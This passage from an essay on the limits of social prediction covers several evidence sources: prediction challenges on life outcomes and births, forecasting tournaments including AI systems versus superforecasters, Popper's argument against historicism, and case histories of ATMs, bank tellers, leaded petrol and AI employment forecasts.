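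The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average for every family, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. An R² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. A simple benchmark did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

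The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. All the teams predicted poorly for the same families, mainly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, especially when the event is rare. Suppose that 6% of families face eviction, and that a model correctly identifies a tenth of families as having a 24% risk and the rest as having a 4% risk. Its R² is only about 0.06, because most families in the high-risk group keep their homes. But a charity with a limited budget would do much better by helping that group than by choosing families at random. The same model would be a poor basis for removing a child from a family, since it would be wrong about most of the families it picked out.

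Six outcomes are also a small sample of what can happen to a family. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain in R² over a benchmark that used a single variable was 0.01.

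A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to change slowly or, like height, follow a fairly regular course. Even for them, complex models often did little better than simple ones. A model that used only a child's sex and height for their age at nine predicted height at fifteen about as well as the best of thousands of models.

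These results cover 2,121 families, because Cantrell and colleagues kept the other half of the sample for a final check. They also used only well-established methods. Newer ones, such as models already trained on many other tables of data, might do better.

### Births

If small samples are what makes prediction hard, Dutch government registers could help, because they cover the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers used information up to 2020 about Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The first round used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. A smaller group of teams then used registers of about six million people, with records of income, education, housing and family ties.

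Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those three years. A model that predicted "no child" for everyone would therefore have been right 85% of the time without identifying a single future parent. To avoid rewarding this, the organisers used a score called F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of predicted parents who really do have a child. Recall is the share of actual parents whom the model picked out. The formula is

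F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 scores range from 0, for a model that finds no parents, to 1, for a perfect model. The best model using registers had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76.

The survey model scored higher partly because 22% of the people in its sample had a child, and F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common. When Sivak and colleagues matched the share of people who had a child to that in the registers, the survey model's score dropped to 0.63. But when they tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors, although it had learned from about 4,000 times as many people.

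Predictions from the survey were better because it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model using only this answer scored 0.64, while one using age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25. The registers did not record intentions, and millions of tax and housing records did not make up for that.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible score. In their simulation, everyone sticks to a definite plan about having children, and the forecaster knows the plan. Chance affects only how long conception takes, whether a pregnancy ends in a birth, and whether contraception fails. The ceiling was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception. Better biological data might raise it, since some of what looks like luck in conception may have causes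 that doctors could measure. But the simulation leaves out that real people change their minds, separate and lose their jobs. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate.

### Chance or missing information

None of these contests proves that lives are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) points out that a score measures how well certain models did on a certain dataset. To conclude that the outcome itself is unpredictable, researchers must also rule out other explanations, including too few cases and important features that nobody recorded. Sara McLanahan, who co-organised the Fragile Families Challenge, thought it too early to say whether luck played a major role or social scientists were missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

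When a dataset has thousands of variables but a small sample, an algorithm can learn patterns that exist only by chance in its training data. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, Ian Lundberg, another of the organisers, explains that data on more people would reduce this error, but that long-term studies rarely follow more than a few thousand. The Dutch registers cover many more people, yet the gains from adding people became marginal after about 100,000. Sample size therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least for births.

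The objection about missing features is stronger, and the Dutch survey supports it, since a single question about intentions improved predictions more than any modelling did. There may be other such questions that nobody has thought to ask. But society can be hard to predict even if outcomes aren't random. If a forecast depends on the private plans of millions of people, and nobody can collect them, the forecaster is no better off than if the outcome were random. Hayek made this point about prices. The difference between randomness and missing information matters when someone can collect the information, as the Dutch survey did. Asking is less likely to help with a technology that people have never used, because they may not yet know what they would do with it.

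### From individuals to totals

People who ask what a new technology will do to society usually want to know about aggregates, such as unemployment, wages or the share of voters who believe a false story, rather than whether a particular person will lose a job or a particular post will spread. Low accuracy in predicting individual outcomes does not imply low accuracy in predicting aggregates.

The publisher's novels show why. Suppose she now issues lists of 100 novels, each list either all good or all poor, and wants to predict average sales per novel on each list. Good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the variance due to luck falls from 1,000,000 to 10,000, while the difference between good and poor lists still contributes 250,000. The ceiling on R² rises from 0.2 to 0.96, although she knows no more about any single novel. Similarly, in an earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues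 cite, the model had an R² of 0.34 for individual cascades, but its predictions matched the average size of cascades with an R² of 0.98. Cantrell and colleagues also found that scales, which combine several survey answers about the same person, were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02.

As with firms that share an algorithm, averaging helps much less when the same chance events affect every novel on a list. If a recession or a craze makes the correlation between any two novels 0.25, R² for the lists can be at most 0.49. Totals can also jump when people copy one another, as the number of rioters did in Granovetter's crowd.

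The Dutch figures show how differently individual luck and shared causes affect a total. If six million people each have a 15% chance of having a child within three years, about 900,000 will, and luck will change that number by only about a thousand. But if rising rents reduce everyone's chance by one percentage point, 60,000 fewer people will have a child. A demographer can therefore ignore most of what makes individual births unpredictable, but has to foresee changes that affect everyone. Some totals are also easier to predict because nearly all the people to be counted have already been born. A ministry can estimate how many children will start school in four years without predicting anyone's decisions. Estimating the number in fifteen years is harder because it depends on future birth rates, and Sivak and colleagues describe the path of fertility in rich countries as uncertain.

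### How well experts forecast society-wide change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes the best test of expert forecasts of social averages, a pair of forecasting tournaments. Teams of social scientists received data on past trends and made monthly forecasts for the following year on subjects including political polarisation, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second, six months later, had 120, and teams could update their earlier forecasts using new data.

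On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as extending a straight line, predicting the historical average or assuming that the next value would be close to the last one. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

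This shows that knowledge of social science added little, on average, to knowledge of the recent trend. The averages may still have been predictable, because a straight line can be a very good forecast of something that changes slowly. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* reports a similar result from comparing forecasts for 60 survey questions with the answers people gave in 2021. The method under test reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with a benchmark, but it did no better than extending past trends.

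These simple methods work as long as the future resembles the past. They are likely to be least useful for predicting the effects of a technology that matters because it breaks a trend. A straight line through thirty years of newspaper sales would have forecast sales well for many years, but very badly once readers moved online.

Crowds of forecasters have a good record on a wider range of questions. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million forecasts on four platforms found that events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, though the forecasts were biased in some highly consequential areas. This property is called calibration. When forecasts are calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration helps people plan for several outcomes, but it does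 not mean that the crowd knows which one will happen, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated without being able to predict any single toss.

### Sunstein's argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that missing information will still limit prediction even if AI processes far more data than any person could. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he says that AI could not have predicted in 2014 that Donald Trump would win the presidency twice, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not to randomness. Too many factors affect such outcomes, and people influence one another in ways that no dataset captures. Sunstein thinks AI faces the same lack of knowledge that Hayek saw in central planning during the dispute the title refers to, which was about whether socialist planners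 could do without market prices.

In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, he gives similar examples: revolutions, hit songs and whether two people will fall in love. He argues that a romantic spark may depend on the weather that morning or on something that happened in childhood. He also cites the Fragile Families Challenge.

Martin and colleagues disagree with Sunstein about why predictions score poorly. In their Twitter simulation, followers pass on posts at random. Sunstein would presumably say that whether a follower passes on a post depends on facts nobody recorded, such as whether the follower was busy at the time. A contest cannot settle this, because scores would be equally low under either explanation.

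Sunstein's examples are also unusually hard to predict, because they are single, extreme outcomes chosen after the fact. In 2005 nobody could have named the biggest star of the 2010s, but a forecaster could safely have said that a few performers would get most of the attention, as they did in every world in Music Lab. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein concedes that a powerful AI with rich data might give accurate probability ranges even in a complex system, and that these ranges may narrow as AI improves. For some problems, though, he thinks they will never narrow enough to be useful. His argument therefore leaves room for predicting patterns, which is enough for a great deal of policy.

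### AI systems as forecasters

Since Sunstein first made his argument, AI systems have become very good at forecasting. The usual test grew out of tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, in which people gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains the Brier score that the organisers used, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if the event occurs and 1.28 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. People with exceptionally good records became known as superforecasters.

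In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems typically search for news, break a question into smaller ones and combine the answers of several models. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters, in which a score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it scored −0.26, a gap far too small to be significant, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

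Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a large open tournament. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

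Others object to how ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this reliance on two-year-old forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute also lists the old baseline among its caveats. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season, and their results were also nearly level.

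A different criticism concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including AI systems and human groups. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none could be shown to have beaten it. Good scores on these questions may therefore owe a lot to the crowd that set the price. The result is also consistent with a ceiling on prediction, where the price already contains most of what anyone could know about the event.

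Matching the best human forecasters does not mean that AI systems predict well, so it does not refute Sunstein, who said that no human could have foreseen his examples either. If AI systems went on to beat superforecasters by a wide margin, that would show that much of what looked like luck was a lack of skill. If they levelled off near the human level, it would be evidence that both were close to the limit of what can be predicted. The systems caught up too recently to tell which will happen.

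The questions are also mostly about the near future. In the spring Metaculus contest, every question had an answer by the end of May 2026, and a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers also skew towards the shortest periods. Most institutions and habits stay the same over a few months, so a forecaster can start from the current situation and adjust slightly. The effects of a technology on schools or families may take years to appear, which gives people much longer to respond to one another.

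Someone deciding whether to release a technology also needs to forecast the difference it would make, such as how much higher or lower unemployment would be with it than without it. Ordinary forecasting questions are about what will happen, such as whether unemployment will rise next year. Alexander reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted expected the systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

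A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead about causes. Places that adopt a technology early may already be richer, so a forecaster could correctly predict that adopters will have higher wages even if the technology raised no one's pay. Checking a causal forecast would require seeing the same society with and without the technology. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they like. This can show whether a system distinguishes causes from correlations. However, the game's rules stay fixed, while people living with a new technology can change the rules they live by.

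## Why the effects of earlier technologies were hard to foresee

Discoveries can change the rules people live by. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that this alone makes part of the future unpredictable. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that scholars can use to predict its next stages, and his main example was Marx.

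### Popper's argument

The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper wrote in his preface, which naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, that he had previously shown only that historicism was a poor method, but now believed he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

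The first premise is hard to deny. Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it, since the steam engine changed history whatever had led to its invention. Denying the second leads to a contradiction, because anyone who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. A doctor in 1900 who could say what penicillin was and how to make it would have discovered it before Alexander Fleming.

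Popper's argument shows only that the content of a discovery is unpredictable. It does not rule out pattern predictions, such as a buyer's expectation that next year's computers will be faster. His conclusion that history cannot be predicted is also too broad, because much of history depends only weakly on new knowledge. Popper accepted this, and said he had ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. A detailed prediction of life in fifty years is therefore impossible. It is much safer to estimate how many people will be over seventy in twenty years, although a medical discovery could still make that estimate wrong.

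Popper thought that social scientists could make conditional forecasts and discover limits, for example that a government cannot put tariffs on farm imports and reduce the cost of living at the same time. He was warier of relying on trends, because a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade, and because there is only one human history to learn from. Farnam Street quotes his point that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee that it would turn into a butterfly. Mises Wire notes that some readers object that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable stages. If they are right, Popper's argument does not refute him.

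Lack of knowledge is only one reason why people fail to foresee what their actions will lead to. Twelve years before his essay on self-fulfilling prophecies, Merton listed five in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936):

- Ignorance. People do not know enough, and learning more takes time and money that they need for other things.
- Error. They often assume, for instance, that what worked last time will work again.
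- Interest. People may want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow.
- Basic values. People may feel bound to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Merton pointed to Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and so built up wealth that eventually weakened the duty.
- Reactions to predictions. Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it.

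Ignorance and reactions to predictions limit what anyone can foresee. People's interests and values can also stop them from considering consequences they could have foreseen, so an unanticipated effect may still have been foreseeable.

### Will it work?

A forecast about a technology may concern whether it will work, how cheap and common it will become, or what people will do with it. In 1965, for example, someone might have asked whether a machine could reliably hand out cash, how many banks would buy one, and what would happen to the clerks who did that job. Forecasters have answered some of these kinds of questions better than others.

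Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, examined 81 predictions about ground warfare technology in 2020. The predictions came from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them, giving partial credit to those that came partly true. A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically advanced country had built and successfully tested the system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as quite high.

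Kott and Perconti chose this undemanding standard because whether an army uses a weapon depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. A forecast of a robotic scout vehicle therefore counted as correct even if no army had sent one into battle. The same works contained forecasts of how armies would fight in 2020, but Kott and Perconti did not score them. They also left out statements too vague to assess, which probably raised the hit rate, and treated "may be possible if research succeeds" as a flat prediction, which probably lowered it. Armies also pay for research into the weapons their officers expect, so some of these forecasts may have helped bring about the developments they predicted.

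Forecasts score lower under stricter tests of timing, which suggests that it is easier to predict that something can be built than when it will be. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 review by Fye and colleagues, in which a predicted event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would pass if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. Forecasts of up to ten years passed 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time.

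Forecasts have also been more accurate in some fields than in others. In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. About 80% of those in computing and communications had arrived, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Karnofsky gives the overall figure as about 45% in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as being 90–95% sure, and so concluded that they had been grossly overconfident. The list would still have served a planner reasonably well as a set of possibilities, but not as a set of firm predictions.

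### How cheap and how common?

Popper argued that watching a single caterpillar develop would not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. This is less of a problem for predicting the costs of technologies, because there are many technologies to compare. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then forecast each technology's costs from various past dates, assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, and compared them with the actual costs.

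Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1)

where μ is the technology's usual yearly change and n is a random shock. Because the shocks add up and never wear off, one good or bad year shifts the whole future path. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

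The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the yearly rate μ, since even a small mistake is repeated every year. When m is 5, the expression equals 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast. The squared error is therefore 25 times as large, and the typical error five times as large. The real errors grew as the formula predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next.

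A forecaster can therefore say how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. With 33 years of data, the method gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030 and a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The range is very wide, but an investor who knows the range can plan for it. Experts have sometimes done worse without such a range. For several decades, they underestimated the future cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three.

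Nuclear electricity was one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, because its cost had risen. They chose which technologies to drop using the complete records, including the years their forecasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1960 could not have been sure that solar power would improve and nuclear power would not, so the method works best once a technology has begun to show whether it is improving. It also needs a cost record, which a new invention lacks.

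Information about production does not remove the remaining uncertainty. Under Wright's law, costs fall as manufacturers make more units, not simply as time passes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time alone. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

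There is less evidence on how well people forecast the spread of technologies. Kott and Perconti cite a report by William Halal (2013) on forecasts of when various technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That is a good record, but the assessment apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached 30%.

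### What will people do with it?

In 2022 Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he wanted to know how seriously to take long-range forecasts about AI. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their stories. It sorted the predictions into those about what technology would be able to do and those about how technology would interact with the economy or with culture. Karnofsky did not compare these groups directly, but they can be compared using his totals. The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead and excludes those Arb judged ambiguous.

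| Writer | Correct on what technology could do | Correct on its interaction with the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted the economy and culture less accurately than the technology itself. This fits the idea that people's responses are harder to foresee than devices, but the two sets of predictions may not have been equally difficult. The sample is also small, with only three writers, one of whom made most of the predictions.

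One of Clarke's successes shows how much the scoring depends on wording. In 1964 he predicted that satellites would let people conduct their business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky assumed this meant a business call, and Arb marked it correct. If Clarke had predicted that most office workers would therefore leave London, he would have been wrong. Arb also changed its assessment of the prediction's difficulty, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

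Scoring in hindsight has deeper problems. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. The scorers had to guess how surprising a claim would have seemed decades earlier, even though they already knew the outcome. There is also no natural standard for a good score. A writer can be right every time by predicting the obvious, as Heinlein sometimes did, for example when he predicted that there would be no time travel. Of his 17 difficult predictions that Arb could settle, one was correct. A hit rate also leaves out the important developments that nobody predicted.

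Forecasts about institutions are sometimes right. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters expected nine of them to happen and nine not to, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about one time in twenty. But a list of yes-or-no questions covers only the possibilities that somebody thought to include. Early forecasters of what would happen to bank tellers seem to have left out the response that mattered most to the tellers.

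### Cash machines and bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits, so people expected banks to employ fewer tellers. A 1973 *New York Times* article reported that the machines might replace up to 75% of tellers, according to *ATMs didn’t reduce tellers but today’s tech will*, a blog post by MX, a company that sells banking software. More than twenty years later, *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (Morisi, 1996), an article in a US government journal, still suggested that the machines might have contributed to falling employment in banks, along with bank failures and mergers.

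Automated teller machines (ATMs) made bank transactions cheaper, as their makers had hoped. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Yet between 1985 and 2002, as the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000, the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000 (*Creative destruction from ATMs*, Econlife, 2015).

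In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen reports that the average number of tellers in an urban bank branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services.

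On Bessen's figures alone, the number of urban teller jobs would have fallen by 7%, from 2,000 (20 tellers in each of 100 branches) to 1,859 (13 in each of 143). The number of branches would have had to grow by 54%, rather than 43%, to make up fully for the smaller staff at each one. The extra branches offset most of the loss, but if banks had opened somewhat fewer, teller jobs would have declined as people expected.

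Oks quotes the economist David Autor, who attributes the new branches partly to deregulation that let banks open more of them. According to the Federal Reserve Board, many commercial bank branches also replaced those of savings associations, a different kind of lender. Counting both, the number of branches rose by 12%, while the US population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005. Bessen's mechanism is plausible, but his figures do not show how many branches or tellers there would have been without cash machines.

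By the time the story became popular, teller jobs were already disappearing. The United States had 342,000 full-time tellers in 2007, 332,000 in 2010, 264,000 in 2015, when Bessen's article appeared, and 163,000 in 2023, though the number rose to 183,000 by 2025 (FRED, *Employed full time*). The country also has roughly 20,000 fewer bank branches than at the peak around 2010, when it had more than 90,000 (Richmond Fed, 2025).

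Oks attributes the decline in teller jobs to the smartphone, arguing that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, while banking apps removed most customers' reasons to visit one. The timing supports him, since teller employment was about the same in 2010 as before the financial crisis, and its later decline continued after the banks had recovered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* also names online banking as a cause, but adds that newer, more capable cash machines will reduce the number of tellers per branch. It projects that teller employment will fall a further 13% by 2035.

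Oks goes too far when he writes that there are far fewer tellers today than when the cash machine was created. His figures cover only full-time workers, and many tellers work part-time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, while Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* gives just under 300,000 for 1970 and about 600,000 for 2010. By these counts, the number of tellers doubled between 1970 and 2010, then lost most of that gain by 2025. The 1973 forecast would therefore have looked wrong in 2005 but might have seemed more reasonable by 2025.

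Much of this was partly foreseeable. Economists had known since the nineteenth century that a cheaper process can raise demand enough to protect the jobs of the people who carry it out. Bessen's example is weaving, where power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. A forecaster in 1973 could have soundly predicted that tellers would lose jobs unless banks opened many more branches. To predict the number of jobs, the forecaster would also have needed to know how banks would compete and how legislators would change the rules. Predictions for the years after 2010 would also have required foreseeing the smartphone, and Popper said nobody can have that kind of knowledge in advance.

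Timing was also hard to foresee. A 1997 presentation published by the New York Fed described large branch networks as "increasingly onerous" and predicted that electronic technology would make remote banking practical. This eventually proved largely right, but the number of branches kept rising for another thirteen years. A bank that closed most of its branches in 1997 might have lost its customers by acting too early.

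### When somebody did know

The tellers' story is a fair example of an effect that nobody could have forecast in detail, but the danger of leaded petrol was foreseen early. In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before people noticed. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but cautioned that wider use might create new dangers and called for further research at public expense. Sales continued, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research. The United States did not complete its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

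Henderson had foreseen both the harm and the slow response to it, a version of what scholars later called the Collingridge dilemma. Interest, rather than ignorance (the first item on Merton's list), seems to explain why the companies went ahead, since they had a profitable product and the damage would come later, to other people. The teachers who warned Ofqual about undeserved low grades were in a similar position to Henderson. In such cases "nobody could have known" is an excuse, because someone who knew of the harm, or had good reason to suspect it, told the people in charge.

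Warnings need the same scrutiny as other forecasts, however. A historian who looks for someone who predicted a disaster will usually find one, and may overlook the people who predicted disasters that never came. The forecast that machines would replace three-quarters of bank tellers was also a warning. Henderson's warning about leaded fuel was better supported when he made it, because doctors knew that lead was poisonous and the additive had already killed people. He could not have said how many people the fuel would harm, but yearly measurements of lead in the blood of people living near busy roads would not have required a forecast.

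## Forecasts of AI's social effects compared with what happened

People who predicted that cash machines would replace most bank tellers were right about what the machines could do but wrong about how banks would respond. Forecasts about AI can fail in the same way, or because the forecaster was wrong about the technology itself. A capability forecast concerns what a system will be able to do, such as solve a mathematics problem or find a tumour on a scan. A forecast of its social effects also depends on who buys the system, what they use it for and how other people respond. Many forecasts about AI include dates and numbers, so it is often possible to tell whether a forecast was wrong about the technology or about people's response to it.

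### Capabilities

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

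| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
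| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

AI researchers' forecasts were further off on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. One event cannot refute that forecast, since about one in fourteen events given a 7% chance should happen, but he also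 underestimated AI's progress on the two benchmarks.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small early gains. On the kind of curve AI progress has followed, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every year, it reaches 32% after four years, but a forecaster who adds two points a year would expect 10%.

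Todd scored most of these forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. By October 2026, progress could already have passed a forecast for December, but no forecast for December could yet have proved too high. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may still prove too high. But the timing of the scoring cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 32% and 94%.

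The forecasts of society's response, in the last two rows of the table, were also too low. People started using AI and paying for it faster than most forecasters had expected. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

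### From tasks to jobs

The best-known forecast about AI and employment dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had experts judge whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702. Their figure was an estimate of what machines could technically do, although many readers took it for a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. Unemployment in the United States was about 7% in 2013. It was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

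The estimate also depended heavily on Frey and Osborne's choice to assess whole occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues made a new estimate for the OECD, using the tasks that individual workers reported doing. People with the same job title often do different things, including some that machines do badly. Arntz and her colleagues found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

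At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published ten years later, reports that the United States has a persistent shortage of radiologists, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of over a month.

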